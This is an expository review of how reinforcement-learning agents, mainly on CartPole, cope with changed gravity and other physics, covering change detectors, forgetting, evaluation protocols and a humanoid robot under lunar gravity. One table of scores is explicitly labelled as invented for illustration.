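Training for difficult conditions often reduces performance in ordinary ones. In the image-recognition experiments in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, the best method raised accuracy against a strong set of deliberate attacks from 0.2% to 57.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.1% to 91.4%.

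The paper's CartPole experiment shows no such loss in performance, since every robust method also beat average-case training on the original pole. But the average-case policy lasted only 186 of 1,000 steps, which left a lot of room to improve, and training on harder dynamics may simply have taught the robust policies to balance. Measuring the loss would require comparison with an ordinary policy that is already close to perfect at 9.8 m/s².

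The scores from Huang and colleagues are better evidence that training for a range of dynamics can reduce performance, although they tested at 15 m/s² instead of the default. Their fixed policy had trained at gravities above and below 15 m/s² but averaged only 1,099 there, less than half the specialist's 2,486. The physics does not make this loss necessary, so it more likely arose because double DQN had trouble learning five versions of the task at once, much as wider hidden variation made Pendulum harder to learn.

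Both averages are well above the 500-step limit of the standard CartPole-v1, so the fixed policy and the specialist would probably have received similar scores under that limit.

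## Whether an agent can detect the change and adapt

Huang and colleagues' method adapts to a new gravity from a small sample, but the experimenter decides when to collect it. Other researchers change the physics without telling the agent, then record whether a detector raises an alarm and how the return changes afterwards. Because they know when gravity changed and by how much, they can score the alarms and the recovery even if the policy never drops the pole. For example, if a network scores 2,500 steps at both 9.8 and 20 m/s², its return shows no effect of gravity, but a detector that monitors its transitions can still detect or miss the change.

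### From prediction error to an alarm

A common way to detect a change is to train a model to predict the next state from the current state and the push. Prediction errors larger than usual for the original physics suggest that the physics have changed.

In the earlier example, a motionless pole leans 0.05 radians and the agent pushes the cart toward the lean. An accurate model of the task at 9.8 m/s² predicts an angular velocity of −0.2765 radians per second at the next step. If gravity has doubled, the simulator returns −0.2607, so the prediction is off by 0.0158. At 50 m/s² it returns −0.2118, and the prediction is off by 0.0647. Whether an error of 0.0158 is large enough to suggest a change depends on how accurate the model normally is. It would stand out if the model's errors usually had a standard deviation of 0.005, but not if the standard deviation were 0.02.

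For small angles, a change in gravity of $\Delta g$ causes an error of about

$$e = \frac{\tau\,\Delta g\,\theta}{D} \approx 0.032\,\Delta g\,\theta .$$

The prediction error is proportional to the lean, so a policy that balances well produces little evidence of the change. If it keeps the pole within 0.01 radians of upright, doubled gravity causes an error of at most about 0.003. Letting the pole lean 10 degrees gives much clearer evidence, but by then the pole may be about to fall. The error also changes sign with the lean, so over many steps the errors average roughly zero while their spread grows. A detector that checks only the average would miss the change.

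### Detectors based on uncertainty

An early benchmark, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), instead used the uncertainty in the value estimates of a DQN trained on standard CartPole. They obtained several estimates for the same state and used their standard deviation as the score for detecting a change. Monte Carlo Dropout produces the different estimates by randomly switching off units in the network, and Monte Carlo DropConnect does so by randomly removing connections. The third method, an ensemble, trains several networks from different random starting weights.

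The benchmark has 18 altered gravities, made by either dividing or multiplying the default of 9.8 m/s² by each whole number from 2 to 10, so they range from 0.98 to 98 m/s². It also varies the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length and the force of each push.

The researchers scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen altered case than to a randomly chosen normal one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table shows the gravity results over five trials.

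| Detector | Gravity (m/s²) | Best AUC | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo Dropout | 49.0 | 0.759 | 0.685 ± 0.069 |
| Monte Carlo DropConnect | 78.4 | 0.992 | 0.824 ± 0.112 |
| Ensemble | 98.0 | 0.833 | 0.772 ± 0.045 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that the ensemble was the best detector for CartPole, partly because its scores varied least. The gravity results can't confirm this ranking, because no two detectors have scores at the same gravity. The ensemble and DropConnect both have results for a pole half-length of 2 metres, where they practically tied, with averages of 0.883 and 0.880.

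These detectors can't respond to gravity directly, because it isn't among their networks' inputs. The alarm score rises only if the policy reaches states that were rare in training, such as steep leans and fast swings. The benchmark suits them because the researchers first found the altered versions on which the trained policy failed, then tested the detectors on those. A gravity change that the policy handles well would probably leave the score nearly unchanged.

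### A detector with a guarantee

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, use prediction error and add a statistical guarantee. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state into a short random code and reconstruct it from that code and the current state. Reconstruction is less accurate for transitions that were rare in training.

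To set the alarm threshold, the researchers run the policy for $M$ more steps in the training environment and sort all $5M$ reconstruction errors from smallest to largest. For a chosen $\delta$, the threshold is the error at position $5M\delta$. The detector raises an alarm when all five networks' errors reach the threshold. The researchers state that this guarantees detection of a fraction $1-\delta$ of out-of-distribution transitions.

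The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, with $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold lies below 95% of the errors from the training environment, so most ordinary transitions exceed it too. If the five networks' errors were independent, about 77% of normal transitions would trigger an alarm, and if the networks always agreed, 95% would. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, which they reduce by requiring all five networks to agree. This can also lower the detection rate, since the guarantee applies to each network separately. The guarantee also assumes that errors after the change are at least as large as those in training.

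The AUC scores don't depend on the choice of threshold, so they are more informative. For CartPole, the researchers trained an actor-critic agent at a gravity of 10 m/s² and drew test gravities between 0.1 and 50 m/s². They also varied the cart's mass and the pole's mass and length. Across these changes, the new detector had an AUC of 0.737. Monte Carlo DropConnect did slightly better at 0.750, while three other detectors scored between 0.633 and 0.669. The new detector had the highest overall score, 0.759 against 0.725 for the runner-up, but that score also covers random changes to the push and unfamiliar states in the original environment. The paper doesn't report results for gravity separately, so a detector could have done well by recognising other changes, such as a pole ten times as long.

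The method may be limited because its networks receive the current state but not the push. A deterministic policy's push follows from the state, but a good CartPole policy spends much of its time near the point where it switches direction. A tiny difference in state there can reverse the push, which changes the next angular velocity by about 0.59 radians per second, 37 times the effect of doubled gravity in the worked example. The lack of push information can't be the main difficulty for every detector, because PEDM, an earlier method that predicts the next state from both the state and the push, scored only 0.647.

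### False alarms, delay and harmless changes

An AUC score is a poor guide to how often a detector would interrupt a working controller. A detector that checks every step with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about five false alarms in a normal 500-step episode. If errors at different steps are independent, more than 99% of such episodes will contain at least one false alarm. Raising the detection threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but makes small changes harder to detect.

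Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that detectors should accumulate evidence over many steps instead. Their terminology separates sensory anomalies, which alter what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which alter how the environment behaves. A change in gravity is semantic. The standard way to accumulate evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

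$$S_t = \max(S_{t-1}, 0) + \log\frac{\hat p(z_t)}{q(z_t)} .$$

Here $z_t$ is the latest prediction error, $q$ is the distribution of errors under the old physics, and $\hat p$ is their estimated distribution after a change. Errors that fit $\hat p$ better than $q$ increase the sum, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

The threshold sets a trade-off between false alarms and delay. For an average of at least 100 million steps between false alarms, theory gives a threshold of $\log 10^8$, or about 18.4. Suppose higher gravity doubles the variance of the errors. Each step then adds about 0.15 to the sum on average, and the alarm takes about 120 steps, or 2.4 seconds. If the variance quadruples, it takes about 23 steps. Pettet and colleagues' frozen network dropped the pole after an average of 22 steps at 50 m/s², so even the faster alarm would come too late for that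 policy. (The calculation assumes independent errors and a detector that already has the correct new variance, so real delays would usually be longer.)

A detector can correctly report a change that does not hurt the agent's performance. In Prashant and colleagues' tests, an alarm counts as correct at a gravity of 5 m/s², although the pole is then easier to balance. The program also ends the episode when the alarm sounds, so a capable policy would lose the rest of its return. Under Boult and colleagues' regret measure, near-zero regret means the agent can ignore the change. An experimenter therefore needs separate scores for whether the detector noticed the change and whether the alarm predicted a loss of performance.

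Research on more recent detectors has not settled how well any of this works for gravity. *DEXTER*, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, computes hundreds of statistics from a short window of observations. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) reduce these to two, the window's mean and a measure of how similar its last reading is to the earlier ones. The DEEDEE tests on CartPole add correlated noise to the observations or the state but do not change gravity. Both statistics come only from observations, so such a detector could find little evidence of a new gravity if the policy still keeps the pole nearly upright.

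### What the experimenter tells the agent

An agent that scores poorly after a hidden change may have failed to notice the change, or noticed it but been unable to respond. *NS-Gym*, a toolkit by Keplinger and colleagues, helps separate these cases by letting the experimenter choose how much to reveal. The agent can receive no notification, a basic notification that flags which parameter changed, or a detailed notification that also gives the size of the change. The toolkit can also supply a simulator for planning. This simulator keeps the original physics unless the experimenter has chosen detailed notification, and it never reveals future changes.

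Gravity is one of the CartPole parameters the toolkit can vary. A scheduler controls when it changes and an update function controls how, so gravity can jump once, rise steadily or drift at random every few steps. The paper's CartPole experiments change the pole's mass instead. When the mass kept changing during an episode, the effect of notifying the agent varied widely between methods.

| Method | Without notification | With notification |
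|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 149.0 ± 1.8 | 702.7 ± 22.0 |
| Tree search with a 25% weight on a trained network | 109.4 ± 2.7 | 1,392.2 ± 65.6 |
| AlphaZero | 251.5 ± 5.8 | 203.7 ± 1.4 |
| Double deep Q-network | 96.0 ± 2.7 | 100.8 ± 2.6 |

The two planners in the first rows gained most because they could search with up-to-date physics. The Q-network gained almost nothing because it cannot use the message to choose a different push. For the same reason, even a perfect gravity detector would add almost nothing to an ordinary frozen policy unless it triggered some other response, such as switching to a backup controller or resuming training.

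### Learning again, and forgetting

Knowing when the change happened helps an agent that can resume training. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied et al., 2022) compared PPO and DQN in a grid world where the rewards for two kinds of item repeatedly swapped. PPO recovered from many of the changes, but DQN did not. DQN's replay memory still contained steps from before the swap, and its rate of random exploration was already low by then. DQN recovered when the researchers shrank the memory and restarted exploration at the moment of the change, but they had to tell the program when the change happened.

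Their own method uses prediction error both to detect a change and to reward the agent. The agent earns a bonus for visiting states that its model predicts badly, so it explores whatever has changed. This helped PPO recover when the grid world's colours changed. Under higher gravity in CartPole, however, the prediction error grows with the pole's lean, so a large bonus could encourage the agent to tip the pole. The paper illustrates a CartPole shift by changing the pole's length, so it doesn't show how the bonus would work under higher gravity.

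*Fast TRAC* reported that ordinary PPO usually recovered from tenfold gravity changes by continuing to learn. However, training under new conditions changes the weights that produced good behaviour under the old ones, so the network can lose its earlier skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A small replay memory speeds up adaptation by discarding old experience, but that experience could have preserved the old skill.

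### An agent that stores policies for different physics

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) tests an agent that stores old policies instead of overwriting them. The Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent (ENA) keeps a population of 100 very small neural networks, called specialists, and improves them by mutation and selection. When returns fall, it tests more candidates and makes larger mutations. It saves frozen copies of successful specialists in an archive.

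A detector sorts the archive by physics. For each set of physics it has encountered, it fits a linear model of how the state changes at each step. It monitors the prediction errors with a form of CUSUM that also estimates their spread, which matters for gravity because the average error stays near zero. After an alarm, the detector collects 50 more transitions and checks whether the current model still fits them. If not, it looks for a stored model that does, and creates a new entry if none fits well enough.

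The researchers trained the agent on three settings in a fixed order (Mars, Jupiter, Earth) without announcing the changes. They then froze all the networks and tested them on Mars, Neptune, Jupiter, Brown-dwarf and Earth, in that order. The names Mars and Jupiter are misleading because those settings also have different poles. The last three columns are calculated from the small-angle equations, assuming the simulator's total mass was updated along with the pole's.

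| Setting | Gravity (m/s²) | Pole mass (kg) | Half-length (m) | Growth rate $\lambda$ (per second) | Change in $\dot\theta$ per step, per radian of lean | Change in $\dot\theta$ from one push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3.7 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.58 | 1.48 |
| Jupiter | 24.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Earth | 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Neptune | 11.15 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
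| Brown-dwarf | 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 1.61 | 0.29 |

Mars has the weakest gravity, but its short pole falls faster than Earth's. Jupiter's gravity is 2.5 times as strong as Earth's, but its long pole falls at almost the same rate. Each push, however, turns Jupiter's pole less than a third as much as Earth's. The detector therefore distinguishes Jupiter from Earth mostly by this weaker response to pushes, which is due to the pole. Only Neptune and Brown-dwarf differ from Earth in gravity alone.

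In each setting, each version of the agent trained for 500 episodes and played 200 test episodes, and the researchers repeated this 30 times. The table shows the mean number of steps survived out of 500. Reliability is the percentage of test episodes that lasted at least 475 steps.

| Agent | Mars | Neptune | Jupiter | Brown-dwarf | Earth | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pushes | 9.0 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 16.3 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
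| Basic evolution | 311.8 | 321.7 | 144.8 | 170.1 | 321.4 | 38.5 |
| With failure-driven search | 279.8 | 416.3 | 350.7 | 313.1 | 419.4 | 63.3 |
| With archive | 326.6 | 252.4 | 128.3 | 108.3 | 299.9 | 24.7 |
| With archive and detection | 404.5 | 393.7 | 272.5 | 208.5 | 414.8 | 48.3 |
| With search and archive | 474.8 | 352.1 | 277.9 | 281.5 | 450.7 | 58.9 |
| Complete agent | 475.5 | 490.4 | 464.9 | 367.2 | 490.5 | 83.2 |

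Raising gravity from 9.8 to 50 m/s² shortens the random agent's episodes only from 22.2 to 16.3 steps, because random pushes topple the pole quickly at any gravity. The complete agent reached 367.2 steps at 50 m/s², far more than the random agent but well short of the 500 that a good controller can reach. The complete agent's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 153.9.

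The detector matched Neptune, one of the two new gravities, to Earth in all 30 runs. This did no harm, since the agent scored as well there as on Earth. The detector correctly left Brown-dwarf, the other new gravity, unmatched in all 30 runs, but it also confirmed an average of 16.4 changes during that phase, of which at most one was real. Each confirmation erased the agent's current estimate of which known physics fitted best. The CUSUM threshold was nominally set for one false alarm in 100 million steps, but that figure assumes an exact model of the old physics, and the linear models are only approximate.

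The test order also limits what these detection results show about raised gravity. Neptune followed Mars and Brown-dwarf followed Jupiter, so gravity never rose directly from Earth's value with the pole unchanged. Only the last switch, from 50 back to 9.8 m/s², changed gravity alone. The detector identified Earth after that switch but did not confirm a change, because it had not matched Brown-dwarf to any known physics.

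### How the agent chose a policy

ENA's networks are frozen during the test, but the agent still adapts by choosing which archived specialist to use. It keeps a belief $\beta(j)$ about how likely each known set of physics $j$ is, and updates it after every episode:

$$\beta'(j) \propto \beta(j)\; \mathcal N\big(u;\, \mu_{j\pi},\, 0.2^2\big)\; e^{L_j} .$$

$L_j$ measures how well model $j$ fits the episode's transitions. The middle term compares the score $u$, the return divided by 475, with $\mu_{j\pi}$, the expected score for specialist $\pi$ under physics $j$. The agent also updates those expected scores, so it can stop using a specialist that keeps failing.

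This feedback mattered as much as detection. When the agent had to use the specialist with the best stored rating for the physics the detector identified, reliability fell from 83.2% to 59.2%, and the score at 50 m/s² fell from 367.2 to 235.6. The agent was then no more reliable than the version with failure-driven search and no archive. Identifying the physics correctly was of limited use when the stored ratings ranked the specialists badly.

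Adding detection to an agent that already had search and an archive raised reliability by 24.3 percentage points. Detection changed the archive's labels, but it also increased the archive from 5 specialists to an average of 16.4 and reset the agent's performance records after each confirmed change. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Failure-driven search also used much more training, with the complete agent taking about 4.9 million steps per run, compared with 0.27 million for basic evolution.

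### Comparison with DQN, PPO and SAC

In a second experiment, ENA, DQN, PPO and a version of SAC for discrete actions each had 2.5 million steps per training setting, and the comparison was repeated 50 times.

| Agent | Mars | Neptune | Jupiter | Brown-dwarf | Earth | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 401.6 | 443.7 | 75.2 | 238.2 | 442.0 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 488.0 | 497.9 | 21.6 | 379.5 | 498.0 | 73.8 |
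| SAC | 495.7 | 500.0 | 52.1 | 393.5 | 500.0 | 74.5 |
| Complete ENA | 480.2 | 492.9 | 461.3 | 381.6 | 498.1 | 83.9 |

ENA was significantly more reliable than all three, but its lead over PPO and SAC came entirely from the Jupiter setting. At 50 m/s², ENA, PPO and SAC did not differ significantly. So when only gravity changed, a single frozen policy did as well as an agent with a detector and an archive.

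The scores at 50 m/s² also show that a frozen network doesn't always collapse at that gravity, though Pettet and colleagues' network did. The comparison isn't exact, because these agents had trained on three settings, one of them at 24.8 m/s², while Pettet and colleagues trained their network only at 9.8 m/s².

Jupiter is the clear case of catastrophic forgetting. PPO averaged 498 steps on Jupiter at the end of its training there, but 21.6 after it was then trained on Earth, which is worse than random pushing. The drop is probably due more to Jupiter's different pole than to its gravity, since the same policy averaged 379.5 steps at twice Jupiter's gravity with the standard pole. On Jupiter, the cart must gain about three times as much speed as on Earth to change the pole's swing by the same amount. A policy that learned on Earth to limit the cart's speed may therefore stop correcting the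 lean too early.

All three standard learners trained first under Mars gravity and still scored high there after training under Earth gravity. However, a policy learned under Earth gravity may also work under Mars gravity, and if so, the high scores are not evidence that the learners remembered their earlier training.

SAC and DQN were unlikely to retain what they had learned on Jupiter. Their replay memories held 100,000 and 50,000 steps, so Earth's data had replaced everything from Jupiter within the first 4% of the final phase. ENA kept its Jupiter specialists but learned more slowly than PPO, because it used about 85% of its training steps to test candidates. PPO first reached the pass mark on Jupiter after a median of 47,743 steps (about 16 minutes of simulated time at 50 steps a second), and ENA after 106,116. If PPO could relearn Jupiter that quickly, forgetting would matter mainly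 when the old physics return without warning and there is no time to retrain. The study doesn't test relearning, because the earlier settings return only after training has ended.

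## What a score under higher gravity allows one to conclude

In Vicco Zarate and Vicco's comparison, frozen PPO and SAC policies lasted much longer than DQN's at 50 m/s². Gravity did not cause the whole gap, because DQN was already more than 50 steps behind them at 9.8 m/s². The rest may mean that PPO and SAC generally learn more robust policies, but that depends on how much separate training runs vary and on whether the ranking holds under other changes.

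### Default, interpolation and extrapolation tests

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early standard for such comparisons. They built three versions of each of six tasks. Version D keeps the physical constants at their defaults, R draws them at random from a range around the defaults, and E draws them from values just outside that range. The researchers trained each algorithm on every version, tested it on every version, and reduced the nine success rates to three scores. The default score is the success rate for training and testing on D, and the interpolation score is the same for R. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean,

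$$\left(p_{DR}\; p_{DE}\; p_{RE}\right)^{1/3},$$

where the first letter is the training version and the second is the test version.

Their CartPole varies the strength of the push (5 to 15 newtons in R), half the pole's length (0.25 to 0.75 metres) and the pole's mass (0.05 to 0.5 kg). It doesn't vary gravity, but the equations of motion allow a rough comparison. The hardest combination in R is the weakest push with the shortest and heaviest pole. That pole has a growth rate of 6.3 per second, and the cart can correct a resting lean of up to about 19 degrees. This is about as hard as balancing the standard pole under gravity of 25 m/s².

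A2C with an ordinary feed-forward network scored 100% for interpolation on CartPole and 93.6% for extrapolation. Packer and colleagues had chosen the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E, but A2C did neither. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates, so each must be at least 82%, including the rate for policies trained on the default physics and tested in extreme episodes. This supports the view that good CartPole policies tolerate moderate changes, but the test was lenient. Success meant balancing for 195 of 200 steps, which is too short to reveal slow drift.

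Across all six tasks, A2C and PPO had nearly the same default score (78.1% and 78.2%) but extrapolation scores of 63.7% and 48.4%. EPOpt, a robust-training method that updates the policy using only the worst tenth of episodes, raised PPO's extrapolation score to 59.3% but made PPO worse on CartPole, so a ranking from one task is a poor guide to the ranking on another. EPOpt combined with A2C usually failed to learn even the default tasks.

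The extrapolation score also combines results from policies trained on D and policies trained on R, so it describes an algorithm rather than a single policy. An experimenter who wants to know how well a frozen policy from standard CartPole performs after a change needs the separate rates for DR and DE.

### How much one training run can mislead

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained 16 CartPole policies that differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the other random choices in training. All 16 earned high rewards on the standard track. The researchers then put the cart in the middle of a much longer track that lay far to one side of the old one, so the networks received position readings that had not occurred in training. Only 5 of the 16 still earned a high average reward, with 250 as the cutoff. The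 other 11 usually scored below 100.

The longer track did not make the task harder, because the pole obeys the same physics everywhere on it and the controller has more room. The failures came from how the networks used the position reading. Higher gravity does not change that reading directly, so 5 in 16 does not estimate how many policies would still work under it. But the result shows how much policies from one training recipe can differ, even when all of them look excellent in training. The single Q-network in each of Pettet and colleagues' papers could therefore have been typical or unusually bad.

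Suppose two algorithms each produce a robust policy in 5 out of 16 runs on average. An experimenter who trains each once will get one robust and one fragile policy 43% of the time, and may report a large difference that does not exist. Sixteen runs give a better estimate, but still an imprecise one, since 5 successes in 16 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 56%. The experimenter needs about 40 runs of each algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting that one is twice as likely as the other to produce a robust policy (62% against 31%). That many runs are practical with CartPole, which is one of the better reasons to use it.

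Amir and colleagues also looked for a way to pick out the robust policies in advance. They reasoned that successful policies resemble one another, while unsuccessful ones fail in different ways. In the longer journal version, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), they explain how to measure this with a verifier, a program that can prove whether any input in a given range makes a network's output meet some condition. For each pair of networks, the verifier finds the largest disagreement $d$ over all inputs $x$ in the range $\Psi$. A network's disagreement score is its average over the other $k-1$ networks:

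$$DS(N_i) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\; \max_{x \in \Psi}\; d\big(N_i(x),\, N_j(x)\big).$$

The program discards the quarter of networks with the highest scores and repeats the process with the rest. On CartPole, three networks remained after seven rounds, all of them among the five good ones.

For higher gravity, the range would cover steep leans and fast swings. The method might exclude networks that behave erratically there, but networks trained at 9.8 m/s² may all output the same push even though it is wrong at 98 m/s². Agreement between networks could therefore mislead, and the method can't replace a test at the higher gravity.

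### Rankings depend on what changes

In the grid-world experiment by Wibowo and colleagues, DQN, A2C and PPO learned to reach a target on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles. After episode 250 of 400, the researchers changed one part of the environment and let learning continue. In the dynamics shift, the obstacles began to move one cell at every step.

They summarise each response in a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1:

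$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\, Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \frac{T}{H}\,(1-\Delta)\,(1-Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

$Z_{\text{end}}$ is the success rate at the end, and $Z_{\text{final}}$ is the average success rate after the change, adjusted towards the average before it. $T$ is the recovery time, $H$ is the length of the period after the change (150 episodes), and $\Delta$ is the rise in success from its lowest point to the end. Slow recovery lowers the score, especially if the agent's success rate is also low at the end.

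| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observations | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Rewards | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |
| Numerical precision of the policy | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |

Of the changes tested, moving obstacles harmed PPO most, but DQN recovered from them best. Part of the difference in their scores arose because PPO had learned the original task less well, succeeding 73% of the time against DQN's 96%. But PPO's average success also fell further, by 28 percentage points against 15. When the starting position changed, DQN lost 41 points and PPO 14. An experimenter who tested only one of these changes would have recommended the wrong algorithm for the other. Each figure is a mean of five runs that varied widely, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

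In Vicco Zarate and Vicco's test, DQN ranked first with moving obstacles but behind PPO under higher gravity, although both are dynamics shifts. The designs also differed, because the grid-world agents kept learning while the CartPole policies were frozen. Neither experiment therefore supports a claim as broad as "robust to dynamics shifts". A defensible claim specifies which constant changed, by how much, and whether the agent could keep learning.

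Wibowo and colleagues' measure of immediate impact would be unsuitable for gravity tests as they apply it. It is the difference in success rate between the last observation before a change and the first one after it. But each success rate in their experiment is an average over the previous 50 episodes, so one new episode can move it by at most 0.02. All 15 reported impacts lie between −0.020 and 0.004, even where the success rate later fell from 96% to 17%. An experimenter could measure the immediate loss by freezing the policy at the moment of the change and running a separate batch of test episodes.

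### A protocol for CartPole

To compare two algorithms, an experimenter could train each 20 times at 9.8 m/s² with different seeds, choose learning rates and other settings using only results at that gravity, and freeze the policies. Twenty runs are enough to reveal large differences but not to settle small ones. The experimenter would then test the policies at gravities from half the default to beyond the solvable range. Half gravity is a useful control because the pole is easier to balance there, so added difficulty can't explain why a policy does worse than at the default.

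The experimenter should change only gravity and confirm that the change took effect by checking a single simulated step against the equations of motion.

Episodes should last 2,500 steps, to expose slow drift. For each failure, the log should record whether the pole fell or the cart left the track. The report should also state how the policy chooses each push. Packer and colleagues' policies sampled each push from the network's probabilities, so even a good policy sometimes pushed the wrong way. These mistakes matter more as gravity rises. With the same weights, a policy that always takes the most probable push may last much longer.

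Two baselines show how much of a loss in score was avoidable. One is a set of new policies trained at each test gravity. The other is a simple hand-built rule that uses all four observed variables and is tuned only at 9.8 m/s². Six gravities, two algorithms and 20 seeds require 240 training runs in total.

The scores below are invented to show how to read the results. Each is an average number of steps out of 2,500, except in the last column, which comes from the equations of motion.

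| Gravity (m/s²) | Frozen A | Frozen B | New policies (better algorithm) | Hand-built rule | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 9.8 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 1,950 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 600 | 1,700 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 98 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,450 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 10 | 200 | 700 | 1,500 | 2,280 |

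A would look more robust than B if both were tested only at 20 m/s², but less robust if both were tested only at 50 m/s². Gravity accounts for little of B's 550-step shortfall at 20 m/s², because B was already 500 steps short at 9.8 m/s². A's collapse at 50 m/s² is a real failure of its policies, since both baselines do well there.

At 98 m/s², B lasts 900 steps, newly trained policies last 1,800, and the hand-built rule lasts 2,450. The new policies therefore had not learned the task well either, and comparing B only with them makes its score look better than it is. At 200 m/s², the best achievable return is between 1,500, which the rule reached, and 2,280, so B achieves between 9% and 13% of it.

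Averages can also hide differences between runs. A's average of 600 steps at 50 m/s² could come from four runs that scored 2,500 and sixteen that scored 125, while all of B's runs scored close to 1,700. B would then be safer for someone who trains a single policy and deploys it untested, but someone who can test all 20 at the higher gravity and keep the best would do better with A. The experimenter should therefore report both the average and how many runs scored within, say, 5% of the best known score.

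### Lost skill and wrong goals

A policy that drops the pole at 50 m/s² has lost a skill. Researchers also worry about a different failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, often missing the coin. They consider this failure potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that has lost its skills.

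In CoinRun, the goals "go to the coin" and "go to the end" called for the same actions in training but different actions afterwards, so the agent's behaviour could reveal which one it had learned. Raising gravity in CartPole only makes the same goal harder to achieve. A low score is therefore evidence of lost competence, but a high score is not evidence that the agent learned the goal its designers intended.

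The shifted track in Amir and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a test of goals. A policy that had learned to steer the cart towards position zero, the middle of the old track, could keep the pole balanced on the new track while driving the cart off the edge. A different policy could lose control when it received an unfamiliar position reading. Both would earn a low average reward, so to tell them apart an experimenter would have to check whether the pole was still upright when the episode ended.

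A cleaner test would reward the agent for keeping the cart near a visible marker, leave the marker at position zero throughout training, and then move it. A policy that still balanced the pole at position zero would have kept its skill but learned the wrong goal. Changing the reward is not enough by itself. Wibowo and colleagues' reward shift changed the sizes of the rewards and penalties but not the target, so an agent heading for the target was still doing the right thing.

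### A humanoid robot on the Moon and on Earth

*Do Earth-Trained Humanoid Controllers Walk on the Moon?* (Casadesus Vila, Deevi and Gao, 2026) provides the closest comparison for judging whether CartPole results carry over to legged robots. The study used PPO to train walking policies for a simulated Unitree G1, a 33.3 kg humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, and froze them for testing. The policies chose new joint targets 50 times a second, the same rate as in CartPole. Lunar gravity is 1.62 m/s², about a sixth of Earth's, so a policy trained for the Moon and tested on Earth faces a sixfold increase. The same increase would raise CartPole's gravity from 9.8 to about 59 m/s².

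Survival is the share of ten-second episodes without a fall. The table shows results on hard ground, averaged over three seeds with 256 episodes each. SONIC is a ready-made controller released by another team and trained on about 700 hours of recorded human motion.

| Training | Flat, Earth | Flat, Moon | Uneven, Earth | Uneven, Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth gravity, flat ground | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
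| Earth gravity, rough ground | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Lunar gravity, flat ground | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Lunar gravity, rough ground | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Earth, then lunar gravity, flat ground | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Gravity varied between the two, flat ground | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Gravity varied between the two, rough ground | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
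| SONIC | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Under Earth's gravity, the robot fell in every episode with every policy trained only for the Moon, typically within 1.0 to 1.7 seconds and before it had been commanded to walk. The robot can walk there with Earth-trained policies, so these failures were avoidable. An Earth policy fine-tuned for the Moon could no longer stand on Earth, much as PPO lost its skill on the Jupiter version of CartPole.

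Lower gravity also hurt performance, but less. The Earth-trained policies, including those trained on simulated soil, survived 64% to 75% of episodes on flat, hard ground at lunar gravity. Between 30% and 46% of their falls came in the last two seconds, so longer episodes would have produced lower survival rates. The choice of simulator also matters, since six Earth-trained policies survived 81% to 92% of lunar episodes in a second physics engine.

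Varying gravity during training worked well. The policies didn't receive its value, but they could infer it from the last ten sets of sensor readings. On flat ground, one policy could learn to walk at both gravities in the same number of training rounds as a policy trained for only one, and such policies performed only slightly worse than specialists at each gravity.

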